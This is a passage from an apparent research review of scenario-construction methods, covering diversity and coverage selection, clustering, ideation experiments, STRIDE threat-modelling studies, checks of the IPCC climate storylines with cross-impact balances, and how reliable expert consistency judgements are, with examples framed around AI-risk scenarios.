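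Tietje (2005), in *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, and Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, both select scenarios by maximising the distances between them. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, criticise both methods because this can omit states that the participants had judged relevant and plausible. Lord and colleagues designed their method to hold up when people disagree about how to define the factors or what makes two scenarios different. They have used it with CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, for regional scenarios on food security and environmental change.

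The choice of measure can change the result. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use a distance that gives more weight to rare states:

d = √((1/J) × Σ 1/pₘ).

J is the number of factors, pₘ is the share of the candidate scenarios that contain state m, and the sum runs over the states that appear in only one of the two scenarios. Licensed access appears in one of the five candidates, so it adds 1/0.2 = 5, while closed access adds 1/0.4 = 2.5. Scenarios 1 and 4 differ on three factors, as do scenarios 1 and 5, but the first pair is now 1.63 apart and the second is 1.78 apart. The total for scenarios 1 to 4 is about 10.0, and any set of four that includes scenario 5 has about 10.3, so the selection now includes licensed access. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use this distance to map the candidates, not to make the final choice.

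A larger set covers more possibilities, but the added scenarios may resemble those already in it. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between covering the scenario space and avoiding redundancy.

### Covering every state

Requiring each state to appear in at least one chosen scenario is the most direct way to avoid omitting any, and it makes the set a covering array of strength 1. In the example, scenarios 1, 2 and 5 are enough, one fewer than in the diversity calculation.

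Seeve and Vilkkumaa add a preference for plausible scenarios. Experts score how well each pair of states fits together, usually from −3 to +3, and a scenario's score is the average over its pairs, so several good fits can make up for a bad one. A program keeps the best-scoring scenarios, often 1,000 or 10,000, and then searches them for the smallest set that covers every state. If several sets are equally small, it picks the one whose lowest-scoring scenario has the highest score.

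They applied part of this in a 2017 project for the National Emergency Supply Organization, which works to keep Finland supplied during crises. The project had ten factors with four states each, or about a million combinations, and the program kept the 10,000 most consistent. The optimisation could have found four scenarios covering every state, but the client wanted five, including some with states that weren't necessarily in any of the 10,000. The team therefore chose them by hand from the map. The map's two dimensions held only 31 per cent of the variation among the scenarios, so scenarios that looked close together could be quite different, as two of the final five were.

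As the client's request suggests, this approach has a weakness when used for risk. The filter removed 99 per cent of the combinations because they fitted together less well than the rest, but an emergency planner may want to prepare for those. Covering every state is also much weaker than covering every pair of states. Ten factors with four states each have 720 pairs of states from different factors, and five scenarios can cover at most 225 of them.

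### Clustering into archetypes

Clustering uses the same distances to group similar scenarios. The analyst then keeps one representative of each group or writes a general description, an archetype, that fits the whole group. Among the five scenarios above, 1 and 3 form a group, 2 and 4 form another, and 5 is on its own.

Grouping similar scenarios and keeping one representative of each group is the natural choice for describing thousands of surviving scenarios briefly, but it loses the differences within each group. Scenarios 1 and 3 both have strict oversight, slow competition and closed access, so an archetype called "cautious development" would suit them. But incidents are rare in scenario 1 and frequent in scenario 3, where cyber defences are weak. The choice of representative also determines which states remain in the set. If the analyst keeps scenarios 2, 3 and 5, all of them have frequent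 incidents, whereas if the analyst keeps 1, 4 and 5, none has weak defences. In a large group, choosing the most typical member tends to remove the extremes. A group's size also doesn't indicate its probability, since dividing one state into three can triple the number of scenarios that contain it.

Another common shortcut, the scenario matrix, uses only two factors. As Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe it, a team picks the two factors that seem most important and uncertain, crosses their extreme states to get four scenarios, and fills in the other factors by intuition. The four scenarios cover every combination of those extreme states, but the method doesn't guarantee any coverage of the other factors.

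*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) compared an optimised selection with scenario matrices, generic archetypes and clustering. The comparison used Schelling's segregation model, a simple simulation in which people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. The optimised sets were more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than the others. However, the team had designed its method to maximise these qualities, and tested it on only one small model.

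Diversity and clustering both ignore how much harm a scenario would do. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by looking for scenarios that are diverse and also expose the weaknesses of a proposed policy. In the five-scenario example, a government that relied on strict oversight to prevent incidents would want to keep scenario 3, because incidents there are frequent despite the oversight. The method requires estimating how the policy performs in each scenario, for example with a simulation model, and a study of AI risk may not be able to do that.

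## Controlled experiments against free-form idea generation

Pruning and selecting combinations is worth the effort only if working through them leads people to scenarios they would otherwise have missed. Controlled experiments can test this, but most researchers who run them study engineering design, so their participants invent products rather than look for dangers.

### Brainstorming against a morphological box

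Daly, Seifert and colleagues (2016) made the most direct comparison in *Comparing Ideation Techniques for Beginning Designers*. They randomly assigned 102 first-year engineering students to brainstorming (32 students), morphological analysis (35), or design heuristics (35), which are prompts for varying a design. The students worked individually for 25 minutes and produced 439 concepts in total. Raters scored the concepts without knowing which technique each student had used.

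The brainstormers produced more concepts (p < .001), but the students who used morphological analysis produced more elaborate ones. The morphological analysis students' sets of concepts scored lower on diversity, but Daly and colleagues found no difference in diversity after controlling for the number of concepts.

They attribute the lower number to the time the method takes. A student with a morphological box has to divide the problem into parts and think of options for each before combining any, while a brainstormer can start on a first concept at once. The students averaged just over four concepts each. The method's main advantage is that even a small box can contain hundreds of combinations, but students have little chance to use it in a session this short.

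Whether the lower diversity score counts against the box depends on how much time people have. For a half-hour meeting, the uncorrected score is the relevant one, because the technique causes people to produce fewer concepts and the correction hides that effect. For a project lasting months, the corrected score is more informative, because a slow start matters less. But even the corrected score is no evidence that the students with a box explored a wider range of ideas than the brainstormers, which is the main benefit advocates claim for the method. The comparison may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

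The student brainstormers in the 2016 experiment also had better conditions than many real workshops provide, because they worked alone. *An Experimental Study of Group Idea Generation Techniques* (Linsey, Clauss and colleagues) reviews research showing that groups who brainstorm aloud usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. Only one person can speak at a time, people may fear their colleagues' judgement, and the first idea tends to set everyone thinking along the same lines. A morphological box might compare better with a committee talking round a table, but the experiment didn't test that.

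A classroom study suggests the opposite. *Teaching Idea Generation to Undergraduate Students Within the Time Constraints* (Sangelkar, De Vries and Ashour, 2015) describes final-year engineering students split into four sections, with the members of each project team in different sections. The sections learned different techniques over two class periods and applied them to a common design problem. In a third period, the students rated ideas from other sections. According to Daly and colleagues, the section that learned morphological analysis together with design heuristics had the best results.

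This isn't good evidence for the box alone, because the prompts may explain the result. The comparison section wasn't purely free-form either, since the brainstormers also learned TRIZ, a technique that derives solutions from patterns in earlier inventions. Still, it makes sense to combine a box with prompts. *Supporting idea generation with design tools* notes that novices who use morphological analysis to break up a problem still struggle to think of new options for each part. A box shows them where options are needed but doesn't supply any, so a list of prompts could help them fill it. The same may be true of a group listing the states of a risk factor.

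Another experiment seems to favour brainstorming, but it had too few free-form teams to support a conclusion. Chulvi, González-Cruz and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of the type of idea-generation method on the creativity of solutions*, asked 16 teams of three designers and engineers to design an office table for both sitting and standing. Seven teams used TRIZ and seven used SCAMPER, a list of questions about how to modify an existing product. One team brainstormed, and one had no method. A panel of engineers, designers and users gave the brainstorming team's table a novelty score of 0.84, compared with averages of 0.40 for TRIZ and 0.28 for SCAMPER, but rated it lower than both on usefulness.

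### How much of the range one group explores

A systematic method has more to add when free-form groups miss many of the possible ideas. Linsey and colleagues measured how much groups find by giving twelve teams of five engineering students 40 minutes to design a device to shell peanuts without electricity. Two raters independently sorted the finished designs into types. On average, each team reached 36 per cent of all the types.

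Even this figure is generous to the teams, because the total left out any type that all 12 teams missed. The teams also wrote or sketched in silence and then built on each other's sheets, rather than brainstorming in the usual way. Linsey and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary group brainstorming has well-known weaknesses.

Among the teams that could use words, those who passed their sheets round the table produced about 30 per cent more ideas than those who posted them on a wall, but the researchers found no significant difference in the share of types they reached. With only two teams for each version of the procedure, they could have detected only a large difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the number of ideas as a measure of coverage, which matters because brainstorming did best on the number of concepts in the 2016 experiment.

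The rare types are the most relevant to risk. More than half of one rater's types, 19 in all, contained only one or two designs, so no more than two of the 12 teams had found each of them. If three of the 12 sessions had been chosen at random and pooled, the chance of including a type would have been 25 per cent if one team had found it and 45 per cent if two had. Pooling three independent groups would therefore, on average, have missed most of the rare types. None of the teams used a morphological box, so the experiment shows how much room there is for improvement but not whether a box would provide it.

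The way people record ideas can also narrow the range. Teams that could only sketch produced more high-quality designs than the others. Linsey and colleagues suggest that poor ideas, such as dissolving the shells with chemicals or genetically modifying the peanuts, may be hard to draw, so the students dropped them. This filter is helpful when the aim is a practical product, but it would be harmful in a risk workshop if participants dropped a danger because it didn't fit any column of the table.

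### Crossing software parts with types of threat

The nearest experiments on finding harms come from software security. Before programmers build a system, analysts list the ways in which someone could misuse it. One widely used technique, Microsoft's STRIDE, takes its name from six types of threat:

- spoofing, or impersonating someone
- tampering
- repudiation, or denying an action afterwards
- information disclosure
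- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining access that should be blocked

Analysts draw a diagram of the system and pair each element with the threat types that apply to it. All six types apply to a process, three apply to a data store or a data flow, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside user. A diagram with two processes, one data store, one outside user and six data flows therefore gives 12 + 3 + 2 + 18 = 35 pairs to examine. This is a morphological box with two factors, from which the method's designers have already removed the pairs they think don't apply. For each remaining pair, a catalogue lists specific threats to consider.

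*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, covers 57 master's students who applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the third year, the students analysed a version that already had some security controls, and they drew much larger diagrams. In the table, precision is the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall is the share of applicable threats that the team reported.

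| | First two years | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students (teams) | 41 (10) | 16 (4) |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average working time per team, in person-hours | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of what the students reported was right, but they missed about two-thirds of the threats, even with the catalogue in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. For example, the catalogue has 20 entries for denial of service, and the teams missed almost three times as many of these threats as they found. Teams that spent more time on the task didn't tend to find more threats.

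The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, which fits the overconfidence that the car mechanics and students showed in incomplete fault trees. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. A group that finds a scenario box easy to work through may therefore have missed more than other groups.

Because of how the study defined recall, these figures don't measure how well a method finds threats missing from the catalogue. The experts who marked the reports counted a threat as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry, and they used the same catalogue to count missed threats. A real threat with no entry would therefore count as an error. A brainstorming group might be good at finding such threats, but this scoring would penalise it for them. The study had no such group, so its 36 per cent can't show whether STRIDE beats free listing.

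The third year came closer to that comparison. The teams stated the system's requirements for authentication (checking who someone is) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) before using STRIDE, and revisited them afterwards. At first, every team assumed that some form of authentication existed, although the task explicitly asked for it. None of the authorisation rules covered deleting information. After the STRIDE analysis, the teams required hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that expire, and considered how customers could be sure they were dealing with the real system.

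This is encouraging, but the study had only four teams and no control group. The students had spent more hours with the system by the second attempt, so they might have improved without STRIDE. They also had a general framework for the first attempt, so it wasn't pure free listing. Scandariato and colleagues noticed that the later requirements were sometimes too low-level, dealing with data stores instead of the information itself, probably because STRIDE works from a diagram of data flows. A box of risk factors could similarly draw attention to whatever its columns describe.

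### Comparing one structured method with another

Other security experiments randomise the method but compare two structured techniques. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, studied two versions of STRIDE. In the simpler version, analysts examine each element of the diagram separately. In the other, they examine the interactions between elements, which requires a larger table of threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 master's students and a home monitoring system. Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or in the number of correct threats identified per hour. Mbaka and Tuma report a significant difference in recall in the original experiment, but an earlier paper by Tuma and other colleagues reports none.

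Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equivalent, a stricter claim than failing to find a difference, but couldn't establish that either. Experiments of this size are often inconclusive because results vary so much between teams using the same method. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, one team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60. The standard deviation of recall across the ten teams was 0.25. If other experiments have a similar spread, researchers need about 100 teams per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in recall from 0.36 to 0.46, and about 25 for an improvement of 0.2.

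A single positive result may also fail to replicate. Mbaka and Tuma describe two experiments that compared visual and textual methods of risk assessment. In the first, participants identified threats more effectively with the visual method, but in the repeat the two methods were statistically equivalent. The 2016 comparison of brainstorming with morphological analysis had more participants than most of these experiments, but it used only one type of participant and one session length, so it needs repeating too.

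### Experienced analysts and severe threats

Students may be a poor guide to what experts would do. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques with practitioners in industry. One technique considered risk from the start, and the other only after the analysts had listed the threats. The two produced threats at a similar rate, but the practitioners who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. They also developed more detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether the attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

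The case study was small, but its result is relevant to any systematic sweep of a scenario space. If people work through every combination with equal care, they spend much of their time on unimportant ones. A risk group could instead begin with the outcomes it fears most and use the morphological box to find combinations that lead to them. However, analysts can only prioritise dangers they already recognise as severe, and a combination may look harmless until someone has thought it through. In a longer version of the study, covering two industrial cases, Tuma and colleagues found that security expertise only slightly affected the quality of the results. That gives some reason to think the student results carry over to professionals, at least in software security.

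None of these experiments asked people to construct scenarios of AI risk, or compared a structured method for finding hazards with free listing. Such an experiment would be hard to run for rare harms. If 5 per cent of free-form groups thought of a particular disaster and 20 per cent of groups using a morphological box did, researchers would need about 75 groups for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would be too expensive if each group consisted of several experts working for weeks. Researchers can more easily check scenarios that experts have already published, as they have done for climate change.

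## Checks of published scenario sets against the full space of combinations

A published set of four or five scenarios will omit almost every combination in a space of a million, so the number of omissions is not evidence of a gap. Researchers need a way to decide which omissions matter. The best-known checks, which concern climate change, used consistency scores from a cross-impact balance to decide this.

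### How the climate panel wrote its storylines

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, needs assumptions about population, wealth and energy before modellers can project emissions. For its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), a team of experts supplied these assumptions in four storylines. Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, describe the procedure, known as intuitive logics, which starts from a scenario matrix of two uncertainties:

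| Storyline | World economy and politics | Priority of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | globalised | economic growth |
| A2 | regional | economic growth |
| B1 | globalised | sustainability |
| B2 | regional | sustainability |

The team then discussed what each world would mean for population, economic growth, the energy needed per unit of output, the carbon content of the energy supply, land use and the availability of fossil fuels. For A2, it decided that slow economic growth, high population growth and continued reliance on cheap fossil fuels belonged together. Even with three states each, these six factors would have 729 combinations within each of the four worlds, and the team chose among them by its own sense of what fitted together.

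Nobody recorded the judgements behind those choices. Lloyd and Schweizer quote Joseph Alcamo, who proposed linking storylines to simulation models, as admitting that such storylines are difficult or impossible to reproduce because their writers do not state their assumptions.

The team did vary the direction of energy technology, but the summary shows this only within A1, which the IPCC split into fossil-intensive, non-fossil and balanced groups of scenarios. Adding A2, B1 and B2 gives six groups, which the IPCC called "equally sound". Crossing all four storylines with the same three directions would have given twelve. Some of the other six, such as a fossil-intensive version of B1, may make little sense, but a reader can't tell whether the team rejected them or never considered them.

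### What the check found

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, broke the IPCC's four storylines down into assumptions and used cross-impact balances to rank combinations of these assumptions by how well they support each other. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and the IPCC's set underrepresented storylines with highly carbon-intensive development.

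In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* on her doctoral research, which included this check, Schweizer writes that some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing long-term trends, while others described unstable or transitional conditions. She also found that highly carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed any in the published set, were perfectly consistent, and this result held up well when she changed the judgements in the matrix.

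The IPCC included carbon-intensive futures in A2 and in the fossil-intensive part of A1, but the claim is that they deserved more room. The summary for policymakers may have contributed to the imbalance by merging the full report's two fossil-intensive A1 groups into one, which reduced their share from two groups in seven to one in six. The merger removed no scenario from the underlying set, but people who read only the summary saw less variety among high-carbon futures than the modellers had explored.

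Schweizer's tests also showed that one low score depended heavily on a debatable judgement about how strongly global environmental policy influences the energy system. When she strengthened that influence, the non-fossil version of A1, which she describes as having the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent. She therefore recommended treating energy and emissions policy as separate factors. A reader who had seen only the ranking might have concluded that a rich, globalised, low-carbon world was implausible.

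She also pointed out that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, and said that her study had anticipated this. This is weak confirmation because the observations she cites appeared between 2006 and 2008, and she finished her doctorate in 2010, so the judgements in the matrix could already have reflected them.

### Consistent futures and likely futures

At least one other scenario researcher received the criticism favorably. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that cross-impact balances should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and even more useful when combined with techniques that ensure diversity. That round produced the five shared socioeconomic pathways, which succeeded the storylines.

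*The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) makes the opposite complaint. It argues that the high-emission scenarios in the new set assume a return to coal, which may have been somewhat credible when researchers wrote them but no longer is. It also objects that the older high-emission scenarios dominate the IPCC's latest assessment with little warning, and that people too often describe them as "business as usual".

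Both criticisms can be right. Schweizer found that carbon-intensive conditions reinforce each other, according to judgements made around 2010. Her result didn't show how likely the world was to enter those conditions, and judgements about energy can go out of date. A matrix in which fast growth favours coal, for example, will need revising once other sources of energy become cheaper. The carbon-intensive futures she found also weren't necessarily the coal-heavy ones in the later set, so the 2022 criticism doesn't refute her finding. But it does show that a high consistency score establishes little about probability.

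Low scores are just as easy to misread. Lloyd and Schweizer explain that a scenario can fail the consistency test because it is very unlikely, physically impossible or logically contradictory, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between these. They say some people might interpret greater inconsistency as a sign of lower likelihood. Schweizer's own report partly does this by concluding from the scenarios' unequal consistency that they "are not equally plausible descriptions of long-term trends".

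A transitional scenario describes a whole century poorly, but it may be almost certain to occur for a while. A preference for stable scenarios therefore suits climate models, which need trends over decades, better than it suits risk estimates.

A risk analyst should therefore treat a consistent but unpublished scenario as a candidate for the list and estimate its probability separately. In the coal dispute, the most serious mistake was calling a future with very high emissions "business as usual", which presented it to policymakers as the expected outcome. Such a future can still deserve a place in a risk assessment at a low probability.

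### Five pathways from 1.6 million combinations

Schweizer and Brian O'Neill applied the method to the shared socioeconomic pathways while researchers were still designing them. Lloyd and Schweizer present this study as a demonstration of the method's full strengths. The designers had already decided on five types of pathway. In three, the difficulties of cutting emissions (mitigation) and coping with a changed climate (adaptation) are both low, both medium or both high. In the other two, one difficulty is much greater than the other.

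To choose the factors, Schweizer and O'Neill sent a survey to 74 experts and received 25 answers in time. They kept the factors that at least a quarter of the respondents had selected:

- income per person
- population
- carbon intensity
- energy intensity
- energy technology
- agricultural productivity
- extreme poverty
- quality of governance
- water scarcity
- the share of people living on coasts
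- capacity for innovation
- urbanisation

They added a thirteenth factor, educational attainment, although only 24 per cent had chosen it, because workshop participants had discussed it at length.

Each of the 13 factors had a high, medium and low trend, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. Nineteen experts supplied the 1,404 judgements, each covering only the part of the matrix that matched their expertise. Workshop participants made 108 judgements in an hour or less. At that rate, one expert judgement per cell takes about 13 hours of expert time, which compares well with flying a group to a workshop lasting several days. However, the organisers have more work, because they must define every factor and trend precisely enough for experts to answer separately.

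The software then scored every combination for inconsistency, and the worst scored 93 or more. Schweizer and O'Neill kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations, or 0.06 per cent of the space, which scored from 0 to 9. They rated how difficult each would make mitigation and adaptation, and sorted them into the five types.

Each of the five types contained some of the 1,000 scenarios, which is evidence that the designers hadn't invented an impossible category. The two difficulties were both low, both medium or both high in 850 of the scenarios, and the two mixed types shared the other 150. These figures count combinations and are not probabilities. They support Kemp-Benedict's advice about diversity, because a handful of scenarios picked at random could easily miss a mixed type.

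Strong innovation combined with poor governance explained one mixed type, because the world could develop clean energy and still fail to reduce poverty or improve education enough to adapt easily. A second set of expert judgements reproduced the importance of governance but not the role of innovation. The other mixed type, in which mitigation is the greater difficulty, was less convincing. Schweizer and O'Neill acknowledged that no particular logic justified its high trends for population and governance, and that it consisted mostly of worlds that fitted neither the medium nor the high category.

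The sorting also depended on how the researchers measured the two difficulties. They tried several measures and found that switching between them could move scenarios from one type to another. They left urbanisation and coastal population out of the final measures, partly because including coastal population changed the number of scenarios in some types for reasons they considered artificial. So the study shows that consistent scenarios of each type exist under one reasonable set of definitions, but the share of scenarios in each type would change under another.

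Counting pairs of states is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's matrix. Thirteen factors with three states each have 702 pairs of states from different factors. Each pathway contains 78 pairs, so five pathways can cover at most 390 of them, or 56 per cent. Covering every pair would take at least nine pathways. Some of the uncovered pairs may be impossible or unimportant, but five global pathways will always leave many combinations unexamined.

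### Factors that the checker didn't list

This kind of check can find gaps only among the factors the checker has included. If Schweizer and O'Neill had applied their 25 per cent rule strictly, education would have been missing from all 1.6 million combinations, and ranking them would not have revealed the omission. Yet education is important in their results. In the pathway where both difficulties are low, high educational attainment helps to reduce poverty, raise incomes and lower fertility.

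Surveying outside experts can add a factor that scenario builders have neglected. Lloyd and Schweizer say that earlier climate scenarios treated quality of governance superficially, partly because it is hard to represent in economic models. It entered the study because about half of the surveyed experts chose it. The matrix then showed that it affected many other factors, directly and indirectly, which the survey alone might not have revealed.

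Scenario developers sometimes leave out a factor they know about for political reasons. Lloyd and Schweizer note that the link between income, education and population growth depends on the opportunities open to women. But governments approve the text of the IPCC's summaries and disagree about gender equality, so such language wouldn't appear in the scenario descriptions. Readers have to infer the role of women's opportunities from the general trends in income and schooling. The 2022 article similarly argues that the new pathways assume world peace because the IPCC would not dare to forecast a conflict, even though conflict could have a stark effect on emissions. The governance factor in the 13-factor study partly fills this gap, since the World Bank indicators behind it include political stability and the absence of violence.

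The same article also criticises the new pathways for letting populations grow independently of economic circumstances. A cross-impact matrix is better at catching this kind of error, because the experts have to say how income affects population or enter a zero that others can question. It can prompt people to connect the factors already on the list, but not to add a missing one such as war. A company or government writing AI scenarios could have similar reasons for leaving out an awkward factor, such as its own misconduct.

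### When nobody can show that the set is complete

Safety analysts for nuclear waste repositories have a harder version of this problem, because a repository has to contain its waste for thousands of years and a regulator has to reach a verdict. They begin by listing the features (such as a layer of clay), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as the corrosion of a container) that could affect the site. They then commonly describe how they expect the site to develop and add a few scenarios in which something goes wrong.

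For the Belgian repository, Salo, Tosoni and their colleagues instead turned the items that could vary into factors and crossed them. They calculated their bounds on the risk using every combination, so they didn't have to justify a selection.

The same reasoning gives a test for sets that leave scenarios out. Suppose the studied scenarios have a combined probability of 0.97 and contribute 0.004 to the probability of unacceptable harm. The unstudied scenarios have a combined probability of 0.03. At worst, all of them lead to harm, so the total risk lies between 0.004 and 0.034. If the regulator tolerates 0.05, the missing scenarios can't change the verdict and the set is complete enough. If the limit is 0.01, the analysts have to study more scenarios or show that some of the remaining ones are harmless.

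This is a better question than whether the set is complete, which nobody can answer. But answering it requires probabilities, which climate scenario writers have traditionally refused to give. The 0.03 also includes only combinations of listed factors, so the test can't detect a missing factor.

The test is also stricter for AI than it may appear. If analysts could defend only a combined probability of 0.6 for the scenarios they had studied, the upper bound on the risk would be above 0.4 until they assessed the rest. They could lower this bound by identifying states that make harm impossible, such as the absence of a type of system that an accident requires, but not by describing the studied scenarios in more detail.

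### Traceability

Defenders of cross-impact balances can accept that the matrix is subjective, because their strongest argument is that other people can inspect it. Lloyd and Schweizer distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that the method does better on them than intuitive logics. If its users publish the matrix, the method satisfies one of these meanings, that the evidence is open to public view. It satisfies another, that a procedure gives the same result whoever carries it out, only for the arithmetic, since another group of experts could fill in different numbers.

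Hannah Kosow, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, tried to make such claims testable by defining traceability and consistency precisely enough to assess and compare scenario methods. She then applied her criteria to two case studies that combined cross-impact balances with computer simulations. Her work addresses whether people can follow and question a scenario, not whether the set contains the right ones.

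In her 2016 thesis, she concluded that the main benefit for participating experts was helping them analyse, structure and reflect on their own assumptions. For outside readers, she expected the main benefit to be easier access to those assumptions, which makes them easier to criticise. She was right to be cautious, because two exploratory cases can show how the method might help, but not how often policymakers would open a matrix with 1,404 entries or notice a questionable one.

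Traceability is still a serious answer to the objection that a checker merely replaces one set of opinions with another. Anyone who thinks Schweizer gave policy too little influence can change the cells that record that influence and rerun the check, as she did herself.

Few such checks exist. Smaller comparisons for the Centre for Workforce Intelligence in 2014 and by Kurniawan in 2018 also seem to have found futures that intuitive methods missed. But the evidence is probably biased in the method's favour, because researchers who use cross-impact balances have done much of this work and a check that found nothing missing would be less interesting to publish. The method also doesn't always widen the range of scenarios. In an energy study by Vögele and colleagues, simply combining possible developments would have led to misleading conclusions, and the consistency check was useful because it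 narrowed the set.

Schweizer's other doctoral study widened a published range without crossing factors or ranking combinations. She listed reasons why American electricity demand in 2050 might be extremely high or extremely low. At the high end, widespread use of long-range plug-in hybrid cars alone could add about 40 per cent to a simple projection of past trends. At the low end, greater efficiency could avoid about 40 per cent of expected demand. Her range was much wider than the government's official projections, partly because those ended in 2030.

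*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which covers 2025 to 2050, adds uncertainty and shocks to the impact scores to test whether consistent scenarios hold up when real conditions differ from the experts' matrix. Like most recent work, it doesn't compare the resulting set with one that experts wrote by discussion.

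## How far the judgements behind the pruning can be trusted

Pairwise checks and cross-impact balances delete scenarios based on people's judgements about pairs of states. Most of the pairs concern futures that haven't happened, so nobody can look up the right answer. For this reason, Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats consistency as a substitute for empirical validation. Researchers can still test whether different experts make the same judgements, and whether the surviving scenarios change when the judgements change.

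### How far experts agree

A published cross-impact matrix usually has one number in each cell, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The climate study with 13 factors is a partial exception. Its 19 elicitations provided enough answers for two separate panels, which agreed about governance but not about innovation. Most figures on agreement come from related tasks.

Experts can disagree widely when they judge the same items. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored the same items from 1 to 5 on criteria such as the quality of the justification. The average rank correlation between two experts was 0.158, where 1 means they ranked the items identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The closest pair reached 0.88, so a project with only two experts could easily get a misleading impression of how much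 experts agree. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) also found that six security experts gave widely scattered answers to the same survey.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) suggests that judges who disagree may seldom hold opposite views. Human judges compared pairs of research ideas and could call a tie. Two judges gave the same verdict in only 44 per cent of cases, but they preferred opposite ideas in only 10 per cent. In the rest, one judge called a tie and the other preferred one of the ideas.

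If experts behave the same way when they fill in a cross-impact matrix, they will rarely disagree about whether one state promotes or hinders another. They will often disagree about whether the influence is worth recording, and probably about how strong it is. The matrix is therefore more reliable as a rough map of influences than as input to the calculation, which adds up the scores and can give a different result when one score changes by a single point.

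### Merging the answers

Many groups discuss each score until they agree, while others collect answers separately and combine them with a formula. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, recruited experts on renewable energy through the social media platform X and took the median of their 14 answers for each cell, because extreme answers affect the median less than the mean.

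The median of the experts' scores can be a score that none of them gave. If seven experts think an influence is strongly positive (+2) and seven think it strongly negative (−2), the median is 0, which means no influence. Using the median can also exclude a danger that only one expert sees. In the earlier example of rivalry, oversight and incidents, frequent incidents had a score of +3 for promoting strict oversight. Suppose two experts choose +3 and a third, who doubts that governments will respond, chooses +1. The filter then deletes the scenario of high rivalry, lax oversight and frequent incidents whether it uses the median (+3) or the mean (about +2.3), although the third expert's own matrix would have kept it.

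For a risk study, it is safer to run each expert's matrix separately and keep every scenario that survives in at least one of them. This is a lot of work, because every expert must fill in the whole matrix. A less laborious option is to record the range of answers beside each merged score and rerun the calculation at both ends of the widest ranges. Kosow cites a similar standard from the scenario literature, that a traceable account should include areas of low confidence and disagreement.

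In a pairwise check, the equivalent precaution is to exclude a pair only if all the experts agree. If one expert doubts the exclusion, the group has some extra scenarios to read, whereas a majority vote would remove those scenarios and leave no sign of the doubt.

### When a few cells change

The matrix for rivalry, oversight and incidents has only eight scores, so every one-point change can be tested. Each score can be raised or lowered by one point, with the opposite state's score moved the other way, and 15 of these 16 changes stay within the scale from −3 to +3. In 11 of the 15, the same single scenario remains consistent. In the other four, a second scenario also becomes consistent, and each time it combines high rivalry with frequent incidents. So about a quarter of one-point errors decide whether the study includes a dangerous scenario.

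The renewable energy matrix of Thompson and colleagues has seven factors, each either high or low, and two consistent scenarios, one with every factor high and one with every factor low. They published the matrix, so anyone can test it. In this matrix, by contrast, no one-point change to a single cell adds or removes a scenario. Removing the "everything low" scenario would take five one-point changes, all to the influences on the same factor.

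This robustness doesn't show that the judgements are right. Every "high" state in the matrix promotes every other "high" state, and no "low" state promotes a "high" one, so the two extreme scenarios have to be consistent whatever the exact scores are. The researchers acknowledge that the pair may be predictable, and describe both scenarios as unrealistic. They then raised the permitted inconsistency to 2 to get a third scenario, because the literature they cite recommends at least three. In that scenario, people are aware of renewable energy and think it is good value, but find it hard to use. For four of its seven factors, the matrix supports a different state more strongly than the one in the scenario, so the most realistic of the three scenarios also has the weakest support from the matrix.

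Larger matrices give errors more chances to matter. With 15 factors, a state's score is the sum of 14 cells, and comparing two states involves 28. If each cell contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of √28 × 0.3, or about 1.6 points. Suppose that every factor in a consistent scenario is in a state that leads its closest rival by 2 points. Each lead then has about a 10 per cent chance of disappearing, and the scenario has only about a 19 per cent chance of passing the test for all 15 factors. If the leads are 4 points, the chance is about 92 per cent. (The calculation assumes normally distributed errors and one serious rival for each state.)

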